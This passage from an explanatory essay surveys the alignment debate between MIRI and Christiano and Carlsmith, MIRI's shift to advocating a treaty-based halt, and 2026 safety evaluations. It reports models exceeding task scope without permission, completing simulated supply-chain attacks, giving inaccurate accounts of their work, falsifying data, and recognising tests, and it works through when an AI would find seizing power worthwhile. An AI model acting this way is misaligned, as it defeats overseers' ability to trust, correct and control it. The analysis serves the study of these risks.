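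AISI reached a much less reassuring result on September 28. It had put models in a simulated cybersecurity exercise after earlier attempts to solve the exercise had failed. The models appeared to have internet access but could not reach any real system. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which targets software that other programs depend on, in 29.2% of runs. An older model, GPT-5.5, never did so in a smaller set of tests. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off for these tests, and AISI noted that the models may have behaved differently because they suspected a simulation.

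In earlier AISI tests, whose results OpenAI published with the model, Astra took malicious actions in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't specify whether the internet was in bounds, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. A developer can apparently prevent most of these violations by forbidding them, but no list of prohibitions could be complete for the strawberry task.

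AISI also found that Astra often considered the limits of its assignment before breaking them. It sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but went ahead anyway because it thought the action was harmless or because nobody had explicitly forbidden it. It asked for permission in 81% of runs, but in 27% it proceeded after only an automated reply. These findings are some of the best evidence for MIRI's distinction between understanding a limit and caring about it. The evidence would be stronger if AISI could rule out that Astra went ahead only because it had correctly concluded that the scenario wasn't real.

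### Fixing failures one at a time

The contrast between the two sets of tests has led some critics to doubt that OpenAI fixed the underlying problem. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that the company has been training away particular failures, which then reappear in situations the training didn't cover. As evidence, it wrongly claims that minor misbehavior in the coding simulation was almost as common in Astra as in Sol. The system card reports such misbehavior in 13.62% of tasks for Astra and 19.46% for Sol. The argument also doesn't explain why Astra improved on tests that OpenAI built after training. But the AISI results suggest the improvement is patchy.

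The next version of the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was also inconsistent. OpenAI had planned to release it in October but shelved it on September 28, after internal tests. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in these tests the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of its work. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorization and communication with users.

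The new version had also improved in that it was less likely to give up before a task was complete. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it is hard to get an agent to push through obstacles and also stay within its permitted scope. The strawberry task requires a great deal of both, because the AI has to persist through years' worth of unsolved biology and then stop for good once the task is done.

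Safety training may also cause new problems. On November 18, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient. The agent never ran them. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI suspected, but wasn't sure, that the behavior came from training the model to resist malicious instructions.

Developers hope that AI can take over some of this repair work. In August 2026 Anthropic reported a study in which automated alignment researchers, AI systems that carry out safety research, mitigated all ten of the failures they targeted. This further supports Christiano's view of automated research. But researchers can only target failures they know about, so they can't target the late-appearing failures that worry MIRI most.

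Automated researchers also have to be honest. AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging safety research unprompted. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated study of AI welfare. Astra falsified data in 0.17% of 10,000 runs, whereas Sol had done so in 36% of 100 runs. Astra didn't falsify any data in 20,000 runs where the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would do.

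### What good behavior can show

Both Barnett and his critics draw conclusions from how current models behave, but the same behavior can be strong evidence on one question and weak evidence on another. Suppose someone initially gives equal weight to three explanations of how an AI works, then sees it behave well on five independent tests. The chances in this table are illustrative.

| What the AI is like | Chance of behaving well on one test | Weight after five good results |
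|---|---|---|
| Wants what its users intend | 95% | 57% |
| Wants to look as if it does | 90% | 43% |
| Takes instructions too literally | 30% | 0.2% |

The tests have practically ruled out the overly literal AI, as Barnett argues, but they have barely helped distinguish the AI that wants what its users intend from the one that only wants to appear to want it, which is MIRI's concern. More tests of the same type would help only as long as the second AI sometimes slipped up. If it could recognize every test, its chance of behaving well might rise to 95%, the same as the first AI's, and then no number of good results would distinguish them.

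Astra recognizes many tests, or at least suspects them. Apollo found that at the maximum setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 50.6% of samples. Given this and the three days it had for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior weren't substantial evidence either way. In the coding simulation, Astra showed such awareness in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model had voiced a suspicion, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This check is useful, but it relies on the models writing down their suspicions, and OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehavior than Sol's did.

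*GPT-6 Astra*, a LessWrong commentary on the model's system card, distinguishes "mundane alignment" from the kind that will matter once AIs are far more capable. It judges Astra much better than Sol for practical purposes but frightening with respect to the second kind. Mundane alignment is still worth having, because anyone who gives an agent access to their email needs it, as does a laboratory that wants AI to do safety research.

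### What violations can show

The violations are also weak evidence about far more capable systems. OpenAI thinks misbehavior in coding work comes mostly from models being too eager to finish and assuming that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed. Developers can see, measure and partly correct this fault, which is different from having an alien goal and waiting for a chance to pursue it. An argument from the Hugging Face incident to the conclusion that a superintelligence would kill everyone needs several more steps.

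Eagerness would be enough to fail the strawberry task. An eager AI that assumed it could do whatever nobody had forbidden would probably see nothing wrong with posting guards around the plate or building a helper that nobody could switch off. It might do something worse, depending on how far it went to finish the job, and a more capable AI could go further.

AISI's figures may partly reflect differences in skill. The rate of completed attacks rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 6.3% for Sol and 29.2% for Astra, but completing such an attack takes skill as well as willingness. If the older models were equally willing but less able, their clean records were not evidence of restraint. The strawberry task is so difficult for the same reason.

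One model's behavior is therefore a poor guide to how a much more capable model would behave. A series of models is more informative, provided that researchers keep writing new tests and check whether each model had the skill to misbehave. So far there are few results, and they are mixed. Astra did better than Sol on most of OpenAI's measures, but Astra's successor did so badly that OpenAI did not release it to the public, even though the company had been working on this problem for months. OpenAI caught the regression before release, as Christiano hopes developers will with each generation, but only because its tests could detect it.

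## Is alignment all-or-nothing or a matter of degree?

In 2022, Yudkowsky set his standard for success as a pivotal feat of engineering with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He said he wasn't asking for provable safety, and that he would call alignment solved if anyone survived at all.

This is a very lenient standard, but Yudkowsky treats it as nearly all-or-nothing because he thinks practically all the difficulty is in getting from near-certain death for everyone to anything less than that. He thought a team that got that far could probably bring the risk under 5% "with only slightly more effort". On this view, few projects would end up with a risk of, say, 30%, because a project either lacks the understanding it needs, in which case everyone dies, or has it and finds the rest comparatively easy.

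He gave no derivation. One way to examine the claim is to measure progress in log odds, the logarithm of the odds of survival. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano advises people who think the situation looks doomed to maximize log odds instead of betting on one unlikely piece of luck. Reducing the risk from 99.9% to 50% multiplies the odds of survival by 999, and reducing it from 50% to 5% multiplies them by 19. The first step therefore accounts for about 70% of the total gain in log odds. For someone who puts the initial risk at 95%, the two steps are equal in log odds.

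So Yudkowsky also has to assume that what a team learns from the first step makes the second easy. That is plausible if the team reached 50% by understanding its AI fairly well. But another team might be at 50% because it has a promising method and doesn't know whether it works. That team would need a lot of new evidence to reach 5%.

Christiano's estimate of the risk was far lower. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an older interview, he put it at about 10% and thought that excellent work might cut it to 5%. One more researcher might contribute a thousandth of that improvement, lowering the risk by one in 20,000, which he considered worthwhile. Someone with these estimates would value every small improvement, while Yudkowsky sees very little value in one that leaves death nearly certain.

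### Four things that can come in degrees

People who disagree about whether alignment is binary may have different things in mind.

| | All-or-nothing version | Version with degrees |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome | Everyone dies, or humanity survives | AIs kill some people or seize part of civilization |
| The AI's goals | Exactly right, or worthless | Good enough for the situations the AI will meet |
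| The makers' evidence | One attempt decides everything | Many earlier attempts each change the estimate of risk |
| The success criterion | Pass or fail on one task | Safe help with a growing range of work |

Extinction is all-or-nothing, but an AI disaster can fall short of it. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* allows for rogue AIs that end up controlling only a fraction of civilization. Yudkowsky's threshold of a billion deaths also lies between safety and extinction, though he doesn't expect the deaths to stop there, presumably because he thinks an AI able to kill a billion people could kill everyone.

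An AI's makers can have any level of confidence in it between 0 and 1, but they must eventually decide whether to run it. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about how much the makers can learn before the first critical try.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who wrote *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, sets out a graded view in a series of essays. (He announced during the series that he would be joining the AI company Anthropic, and says he is speaking only for himself.) In his terms, people avoid the problem if they don't build superintelligent agents, and handle it if they use such agents only for limited work like mathematics or under tight restrictions. They solve it only if they can safely get the main benefits of such agents.

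Solving the problem in Carlsmith's sense requires more than completing a single task, but it doesn't require the rest of the world to be safe. One developer could solve it while somebody else's rogue AI was about to take over, whereas a pivotal act has to prevent that takeover.

### Goals that are good enough

Carlsmith accepts much of MIRI's argument. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, published in November 2025, he grants that extreme optimization for slightly wrong long-term goals would produce a nearly worthless world. He also expects current training methods to produce long-term goals that are at least that wrong. He thinks the usual argument for expecting an AI takeover applies even to an AI whose long-term goals are exactly right, since power would be useful to it too.

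Carlsmith concludes that developers should try not to give AIs long-term goals of their own. An AI should check whether each action follows its instructions. He compares this to a person who refuses to lie now even if refusing will lead them to tell five lies later. An AI that treated "do nothing else" in this way would not post guards around the strawberries, even if guards would help it obey more instructions in the future.

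He thinks a rule about actions leaves more room for error, because the AI only has to apply it well enough in the situations it meets. For example, image classifiers make mistakes about cats that no person would make, which suggests that they recognize cats in some alien way, but they are still fairly reliable on new pictures. Similarly, an AI might avoid lying because it had learned "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty in training and differs from it elsewhere. Whether this is dangerous depends on which situations make schmonesty differ from honesty, and on what the AI does in them.

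The analogy leaves out how much worse an AI's mistakes could be. Carlsmith says an AI able to destroy the world needs to be far more reliable than an image classifier. He also assumes that the AI isn't faking good behavior. Faking is a separate problem that his classifiers don't have.

Safety doesn't have to depend entirely on an AI's good motives, because its makers can also limit its options. Banks rely on their employees' honesty, but they also use locks and audits. Carlsmith thinks the debate has paid too much attention to the extremes, in which an AI either has perfect motives or is confined securely enough to hold it whatever its motives are.

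His framework compares what an AI would gain from seizing power with three other things: how satisfied it is with obeying, how much it dislikes failing, and how averse it is to the actions involved. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 10 points, obeying at 3 and a failed takeover at −20. If *p* is its chance of success, an attempt is worth

10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 30*p* − 20.

This is more than 3 only if *p* is above about 77%. If the AI also has an aversion to the necessary actions that subtracts 5 points, it won't try unless *p* is above about 93%. If the aversion subtracts 8 points, it won't try whatever *p* is.

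The numbers are only illustrative, but they show what Carlsmith thinks *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* leaves out. Yudkowsky and Soares argue there that an AI with many strange preferences will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, and so will always want more resources. Carlsmith replies that an AI that wants more power will try to seize it only if the attempt is worth the risk and the desire for power outweighs its other motives.

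The same numbers also show how imperfect motives could fail abruptly. The AI with a 5-point aversion would behave well whenever its chance of winning was below 93%, so its makers might use it safely for years. Then a more capable model with the same motives, or the same model with more access, would have a chance above 93% and would turn against them.

An aversion also doesn't cover every route to power. An AI that refuses to lie may find a way to take over without lying. Carlsmith calls this the nearest unblocked neighbor problem and considers it one of the two biggest obstacles to building a corrigible AI. The other is deciding how much weight to give each rule. If a rule is absolute, the AI may become obsessed with reducing the tiny probability that an action will count as a violation. He therefore prefers limited weights, though a large enough prize could outweigh any of them.

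For these reasons, Carlsmith calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange, smarter-than-human AIs to reject chances to seize power. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky that this would work, but if people have to try it with an early generation of AIs, he wants them to stop relying on it quickly.

### Help from imperfect systems

Carlsmith's hope of moving on depends on a period when AIs are capable enough to be extremely useful for safety research but not capable enough to take over, given the precautions people have taken. He calls this the sweet spot and thinks it would be an especially good time to slow down. People would use the AIs to keep safety work ahead of work on more capable systems.

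Christiano also thinks the idea of a pivotal act is misguided, because he expects many contributions to reduce the danger without any single one having to be decisive. Aligned AIs could advance alignment research, demonstrate the risk convincingly, and use up the easy opportunities that an unaligned AI would exploit to grow explosively. He doesn't expect AIs to hide their abilities until they are ready to attack, because developers constantly train them to do impressive things, which selects against any AI that holds back. He expects developers to have an AI that can do something slightly less impressive before they have one that can build molecular machines.

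Christiano has argued that a sufficiently corrigible AI would tend to become more corrigible over time, and Max Harms hopes for much the same. Christiano describes corrigibility as a broad basin of attraction, like a bowl in which a ball rolls toward the bottom from many starting points. If this is right, an AI doesn't have to be fully aligned to be worth having, as long as it helps people correct it and its successors. But Harms doubts Christiano's view that corrigibility would emerge from training an AI to satisfy people's immediate preferences.

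*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* argues that in the original idea of corrigibility, nothing pulls an AI toward becoming more corrigible. The AI must already be willing to accept correction, which then gives its engineers the chance to improve its *other* properties.

In one analogy for the basin, engineers can reprogram a space probe only by radio. They can later replace an awkward program with a better one, but if they send a program that breaks the probe's receiver, they can never correct anything again. Most of the probe's faults are matters of degree, while its ability to receive a program is all-or-nothing. Unlike the probe, an AI might also have its own reasons to stop accepting corrections.

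*Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* makes a similar point about how companies are likely to proceed. It predicts that a new AI's goals will be a mess and that its makers will have to explore and correct them, which they hope the AI will help with. This plan can work even if the AI's goals have many flaws, but not if one of those flaws makes the AI resist being changed.

### One task or a thousand

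An AI would do the strawberry task or a pivotal act only once, so people can accept a much higher risk per task than they could if the AI stayed in use. A single task with a 5% risk of catastrophe is safer overall than 1,000 tasks with a 0.1% risk each, which together carry a risk of about 63% if the risks are independent.

| How people use the AI | Risk per task | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
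|---|---|---|
| One task, then it stops | 5% | 95% |
| 1,000 tasks, with independent failures | 0.1% | 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37% |
| 1,000 tasks, with one shared flaw deciding them all | 0.1% | 99.9% |

If the failures are independent, the safer-looking AI becomes the more dangerous one after 52 tasks. Its makers would have to reduce the risk to about 0.005% per task to have a 95% chance of surviving all 1,000. At Yudkowsky's threshold of a 50% risk per task, the chance of avoiding catastrophe over ten independent tasks would be about one in a thousand. He can accept such a high risk only because he is thinking of one task that prevents anyone else from building a dangerous AI.

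In the last row, the AI either has a fatal flaw or doesn't, and the flaw would appear on the first task, so repeating the task adds no risk. This case is closer to what MIRI fears, since an AI with the wrong goal has that goal in every task. But MIRI would put the chance of the flaw far above 0.1%. If it were 50%, the chance of survival would be 50% whether the AI did one task or a thousand.

Limiting an AI to a single task would still help if its flaw caused harm only when the right opportunity arose. An AI that wanted to escape might get no chance to do so while designing one brain scanner, but several chances over a thousand jobs. A single task also lets the developers leave out abilities that a general assistant would need. If the same flaw is present in every attempt, these are the main advantages of a bounded task, and making fewer attempts helps mostly by giving the AI fewer opportunities.

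The distinction also affects one of Carlsmith's hopes. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* suggests that if a few copies of an AI went rogue in unusual situations, people could use the great majority of the others to deal with them. That works if the copies fail independently, but copies of one model have the same weights, so they may well fail together. In the Hugging Face attack, more than half of the agents joined in.

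The single-task criterion doesn't cover what happens after the task. The AI's owners can't tell from a pass at 5% risk whether they can safely give it a second job. If they upgrade it, they face a new risk from a system they haven't used before. If they switch it off for good, they still need another way to solve the problems they hoped it would help with. The graded view, by contrast, is about AIs that people keep using and replacing, and its weakness is that a risk that seems small for one model can become large over a series of them.

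### Does a small error grow with capability?

Yudkowsky expects errors to grow because he thinks human values are fragile. If a good future requires several things, such as consciousness, variety and contact with reality, an AI that leaves out one of them might produce a future with almost no value. More generally, a slightly wrong goal may match the right one across familiar outcomes, but a powerful AI searches a much wider range, where the two may no longer match at all.

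In an essay on this argument, Carlsmith says it isn't conclusive, because somebody still has to explain when and why the agreement breaks down. He also points out that the argument seems to apply to people. Some of his friends would be happy with a future of endlessly repeated bliss, which Yudkowsky considers worthless. If every small difference in values is fatal under extreme optimization, most people's goals are disastrous by one another's standards, and perhaps by the standards of their own future selves. Yudkowsky doesn't believe this, but to avoid that conclusion he needs a reason why human values would stay close enough together when AI values would not. People have similar brains and upbringings, but nobody has shown that they are similar enough.

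The comparison is a good reason to doubt the most general version of the argument, but it is less reassuring about AI because no human has ever had the power to rearrange the world to suit one set of values.

The strawberry task illustrates the effect of a wider search. Suppose one plan in a million is harmful but fits the AI's slightly mistaken idea of "nothing else", and these plans score highest because they ignore a real limit. An AI that considers ten plans has about a one in 100,000 chance of finding one. An AI that considers ten million will almost certainly find one and choose it. The second AI's idea of "nothing else" is no worse than the first's, but the error becomes fatal because the second AI searches more plans.

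But a more capable AI might also understand its instructions better. If only one plan in ten trillion slipped through, the AI that considers ten million plans would have a one in a million chance of finding one. So the danger depends on whether the search expands faster than the errors shrink. Christiano agrees that people probably wouldn't be happy for an arbitrarily smart AI to maximize any fixed reward as hard as possible. He has more hope for rewards that become smarter along with the AI.

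Errors and corrections can compete in the same way from one generation of AIs to the next. Suppose the first dangerous generation has a 5% risk of causing a catastrophe, and each generation's risk is independent of the others.

| Risk with each new generation | Chance of avoiding catastrophe over five generations |
|---|---|
| Halves | 91% |
| Stays at 5% | 77% |
| Doubles | 8% |

If the risk kept halving with each generation, the chance of survival would stay at about 90% however many generations followed, which is roughly what the graded view needs. If the risk stayed at 5%, it would eventually be fatal. If it doubled each time, an excellent result with the first generation would be almost no reassurance, and people should want to stop after one task.

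Researchers could look for signs of either trend before AIs become that dangerous. Yudkowsky's view would gain support if repairs that worked on one generation kept failing on the next, or if stronger models did worse on newly written tests than weaker models that had the same opportunity to misbehave and enough skill to do so. Evidence for Carlsmith and Christiano's view would include repairs that kept working without being redesigned, and each generation being able to find flaws that researchers had planted in the one after it. Carlsmith also suggests training AIs to follow instructions when choosing among one set of options, then testing how well they do so when the options are very different.

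The violation rates measured so far don't clearly favor either side, since they fell with one model but its successor proved too unreliable to release. Automated researchers' success at repairing known failures modestly supports the graded view. Carlsmith complains that people worried about alignment tend to count only the bad results. He argues that if the Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023 was evidence that alignment is hard, the rarity of such incidents since then should be evidence that it is easier.

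He is right that people should count both kinds of evidence, but they aren't equally conclusive. A repair that fails on the next model immediately shows that correction is falling behind, while one that holds shows only that correction has kept pace so far, among AIs that had no realistic chance of taking over. The AI with the 5-point aversion would produce results like that until its chance of a successful takeover reached 93%.

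## Why did MIRI turn from alignment research to advocating a halt?

MIRI gave up on its main alignment research about two years before it started campaigning for a halt. By the end of 2020 its leaders no longer expected this research to succeed in time, but they didn't expect governments to intervene either. They turned to politics in 2023, after the public reaction to ChatGPT made an international agreement look a little less hopeless.

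MIRI had changed course before. Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because he assumed a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. He decided he had been completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment.

### The research program of 2017

From 2013 MIRI had concentrated on theoretical work, including its paper on the shutdown problem. In 2017 it began a program that involved more engineering, and it kept most of the results private. Soares explained in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the program aimed to find practical foundations for an AI that people could align, without relying on methods like gradient descent. The researchers hoped to find ways to build parts of a mind that people could understand from the start. If they had succeeded, a developer might have had a suitable design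 for a minimal aligned AGI.

At the end of 2019 MIRI reported steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He couldn't tell whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Speed also mattered, because Soares thought the field was working to a deadline and that researchers whose project was moving too slowly would do better to drop it and try something else.

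Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others began different experiments. MIRI wasn't short of money. It spent about $7.7 million in 2020, more than in any other year from 2019 to 2023.

The failure of one small project, for reasons its leader couldn't identify, is weak evidence about how hard alignment is. Outsiders can't judge the project properly because MIRI published so little of it. But it had been the research MIRI's leaders were most excited about, and they were no more hopeful about anyone else's work.

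### Two years of looking for a plan

In 2021 and 2022 MIRI looked for more promising plans, supported its older research on a smaller scale, debated with other researchers and wrote up its views. *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's conversation with Ngo and Soares's post about the strawberry task all date from these years. When Soares published his version of the task, MIRI had already given up the project that might have led to an AI able to pass it.

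Yudkowsky wrote in late 2021 that he didn't see a way out "through hard work alone", and that people could only hope he was wrong about something important and try to be ready to take advantage of it.

### Why MIRI turned to governments in 2023

In February 2023 Yudkowsky gave an interview to the podcast Bankless, and in March he published an article in TIME titled *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. In it, he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike.

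According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and prompted worried questions at a White House press briefing. Later in 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In November, Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, took part in a US Senate forum on AI and submitted a *Written statement* (2023). He recalled that Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, opened the forum by asking participants how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

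Bourgon explained the change in January 2024, in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time and more hopeful that governments would act. Until shortly before then, enforcing a worldwide agreement had seemed so obviously difficult that MIRI put much more hope in using aligned AI to stop other people from building dangerous AI, despite the lack of technical progress. Then policymakers and the public responded to arguments about extinction more sensibly than MIRI had expected. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also impressed some of the staff, who now thought it more plausible that people could build a world-destroying AGI with few or no further advances in algorithms.

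MIRI had lost most of its hope in technical research by 2020, so that loss alone can't explain the timing of the switch. In 2023, MIRI had a new prospect of being heard. Even so, Bourgon wrote that policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us" and that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to. He gave no figures, but an organization that gave research a 1% chance of success and policy a 2% chance, for example, would have a reason to switch even though it expected both to fail.

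Bourgon also thought policy work could be useful even if it achieved nothing at first. Governments might become alarmed later, for instance after a serious AI disaster that people survived, and would then need plans they could adopt quickly.

In May 2024, MIRI (2024) said that its objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and that nothing less would prevent misaligned AI from destroying humanity. Its leaders later became much less hopeful about its remaining theoretical research on agents, so MIRI stopped supporting that team, though it still sponsored some other alignment work. In 2025, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* presented general readers with the case for a halt.

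If governments wouldn't agree to a halt yet, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to impose one later. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compared this approach with alternatives such as light regulation like today's and a standoff in which countries sabotage each other's AI projects. They judged the risk of catastrophe unacceptable in every scenario except "Off Switch and Halt".

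### A halt in place of a finished task

MIRI's earlier plan was for a careful developer's AGI to end the acute risk period by carrying out a small set of tasks. The new plan is for governments to prevent the dangerous systems from being built, which would not require an AGI.

Bourgon's update gives two conditions for ending the halt. Humanity's knowledge, and its justified confidence in that knowledge, must have "drastically changed", and people must be able to keep the systems away from malicious or careless actors. MIRI doesn't want a permanent ban, and Bourgon wrote that never developing superintelligence would be an enormous tragedy for humanity.

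A halt would therefore serve the same purpose as a pivotal act, and people could agree to one without knowing how to align an AI well enough to pass the strawberry task. They would still have to solve a problem at least that hard before they resumed building AGI.

The change of plan depends on MIRI's view that even bounded tasks are out of reach. In the comments on the update, someone who evidently works at MIRI wrote that if AI were easy to use for concrete tasks such as building nanotechnology, and hard to use only for the ambitious version of alignment, they would want people to use AI to stop anyone else from destroying the world. They wouldn't want to make that plan any less likely to work in exchange for a better chance that governments would agree to monitor large computing clusters.

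It is hard to say when humanity's understanding has drastically changed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) suggests conditions under which a single, globally monitored project might proceed with caution. These might include a strong field of alignment research with years of success, an established consensus that its methods would work on a superintelligence, and strict controls on misuse. World leaders could add other requirements, such as a plan for mass unemployment.

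These conditions are sensible, but they don't remove the problem of the first critical try. Researchers could have an excellent record with weaker systems and still be wrong about the critical one. Bourgon concedes a version of this, saying that regulators may have trouble telling when it is safe to go ahead.

### Making people smarter first

Soares proposes improving human minds instead of building AGI from scratch. Researchers could look for biological ways to raise intelligence, or upload human minds into computers. The enhanced people would then work out how to align AI. According to a footnote in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Soares and Yudkowsky think humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment at its current level of ability. Others at MIRI have more hope for ordinary researchers.

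Soares thinks this route is much less risky and that regulators could more easily tell whether it had worked. The route resembles Arbital's example of the fifty uploaded researchers, except that people would have to invent the brain scanner themselves, which could take far longer.

Readers of the update disagreed about how long it would take to enhance human intelligence. One thought selecting embryos over several generations could work, but would take at least decades and couldn't compete with AI development. The same reader saw no feasible way to edit genes for intelligence or upload minds within the next few decades. Another replied that scientists already knew of enough genetic variants to raise an embryo's IQ by about 30 points, and could find more by collecting more data. Even if that is right, a child born after such editing would need about twenty years to become a researcher, so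 the plan only makes sense with a long halt.

Uploading raised the different worry that whoever owned the server would have absolute power over the person running on it and could torture them for subjective years in a few minutes. Another reader doubted that uploads would stay human in any reassuring sense after thousands of subjective years and repeated modifications. On this view, an upload is another superintelligence, built from a human brain, which is harder to check than a well-organized artificial design.

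Several people asked why MIRI didn't fund enhancement itself. A staff member replied that MIRI would probably encourage others to do the work rather than do it itself.

### What the agreement would forbid

MIRI's technical governance team published a full draft agreement in November 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) followed in May. The United States and China would lead the agreement and be the first members of its executive council, which would make major decisions unanimously. Other countries would join the agreement later. A technical body would track chips, inspect facilities and update the limits.

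The limits on training depend on the number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are basic steps of arithmetic.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Only with approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

The limit for further training of a finished model would be lower, at 10²³ FLOP. By 2025, companies had already trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, far above these limits. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous AI, and because better algorithms will make future models of the same size more capable.

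To enforce this, governments would have to know where the chips are. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025, would have to move to a monitored facility. Each H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. At half that speed, 16 of them would take about two weeks to reach the level that requires monitoring and four years to reach the prohibited one, so the hardware limit would make cheating with a single small cluster very slow.

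Chips are easier to control than software because a few companies dominate their supply. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC's most important machines come only from ASML. Inspectors could track new chips from the factory. To find chips that have already been sold, intelligence agencies and police would combine sales records, power consumption data and whistleblower reports. At monitored facilities, inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

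The draft also restricts research. Otherwise, a limit on training would gradually stop working, because the computing needed to reach a given ability has been falling about threefold each year. If 16 H100s were only just safe today, at that rate one H100 would be too much within three years, and an ordinary home computer within five. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research and think monitoring everyone's home computer would be wrong even if it were possible. They would rather restrict the work of the few thousand, or few tens of thousands, of people able to advance the field, and check on them through interviews and whistleblower programs.

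The draft would let people keep using existing AI. It also permits narrow systems, such as those for medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and industrial automation. A program that only predicted how proteins fold would presumably be legal, so one reader's plan to divide a strawberry factory into parts that narrow AI could work on might be allowed, but an AGI that designed the whole factory by itself would be prohibited.

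A country that broke the rules might face sanctions. If everything else failed, or in an emergency, members could take targeted cyber or military action against a project that was trying to build a superintelligence, so the airstrike Yudkowsky proposed remains a last resort. Members would have to explain their actions publicly, limit the damage and stop when the project did.

MIRI doesn't expect governments to accept all this at once. In its suggested sequence, the United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and would begin tracking chips at home. They would then open secure channels between senior officials and warn each other of major training runs. They would agree to binding limits only after testing their verification methods.

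### Soares's case in 2026, and what governments have done

MIRI sought a wider audience in 2026. According to its *Announcing* (2026), it started a news and analysis channel called AI StopWatch in June, and its technical governance team had six new papers to present at a conference.

In a September 2026 interview with Exame, *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'*, Soares, now MIRI's president, proposed that the United States and China treat advanced chips like fissile material, with known locations and international monitoring. He thought an agreement between those two countries would be enough to keep any company or other country from reaching superintelligence alone. But Scher and colleagues estimate that if the two countries stopped without making others stop, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Soares's claim therefore holds only if the two countries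 also control everyone else's access to chips.

He compared the safety teams at AI companies to alchemists who install exhaust fans in the laboratory. The fans help, but they don't make the potion of immortality work. He thinks today's AIs are safe because they would fail if they tried to destroy humanity, so the recent good behavior of language models hasn't changed his mind.

In an interview that Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, published on October 21, Soares put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within ten years above 50%, according to Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement*. Mint puts the estimate of Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, at about 10%. IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings* points out that Soares's figure is a personal judgment. Soares wants governments to halt the training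 of general-purpose AI and researchers to concentrate on narrow uses such as cancer research. He also said he didn't think extinction was inevitable.

No government seems to have officially responded to MIRI's draft, but individual legislators have shown more interest. In MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares say that members of both houses of the US Congress had asked for concrete proposals. On September 8, 2026, Alex Sobel, a British member of Parliament, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence at home and require the UK to seek an international ban. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced similar legislation in the United States.

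In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, the campaigner Andrea Miotti lists these as signs of momentum. He adds that US Vice President J.D. Vance told AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari called in November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

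Miotti heads ControlAI, which lobbies for such a ban, so he has reason to present these events favorably. A bill from a few legislators and a remark by a vice president don't commit a government to anything, but they go well beyond the press briefing questions that had encouraged MIRI in 2023. Miotti says lawmakers also took notice because of the Hugging Face attack and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who gave a public warning. Bourgon had predicted that a frightening but survivable event would have roughly this effect.

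### Disagreement about giving up on research

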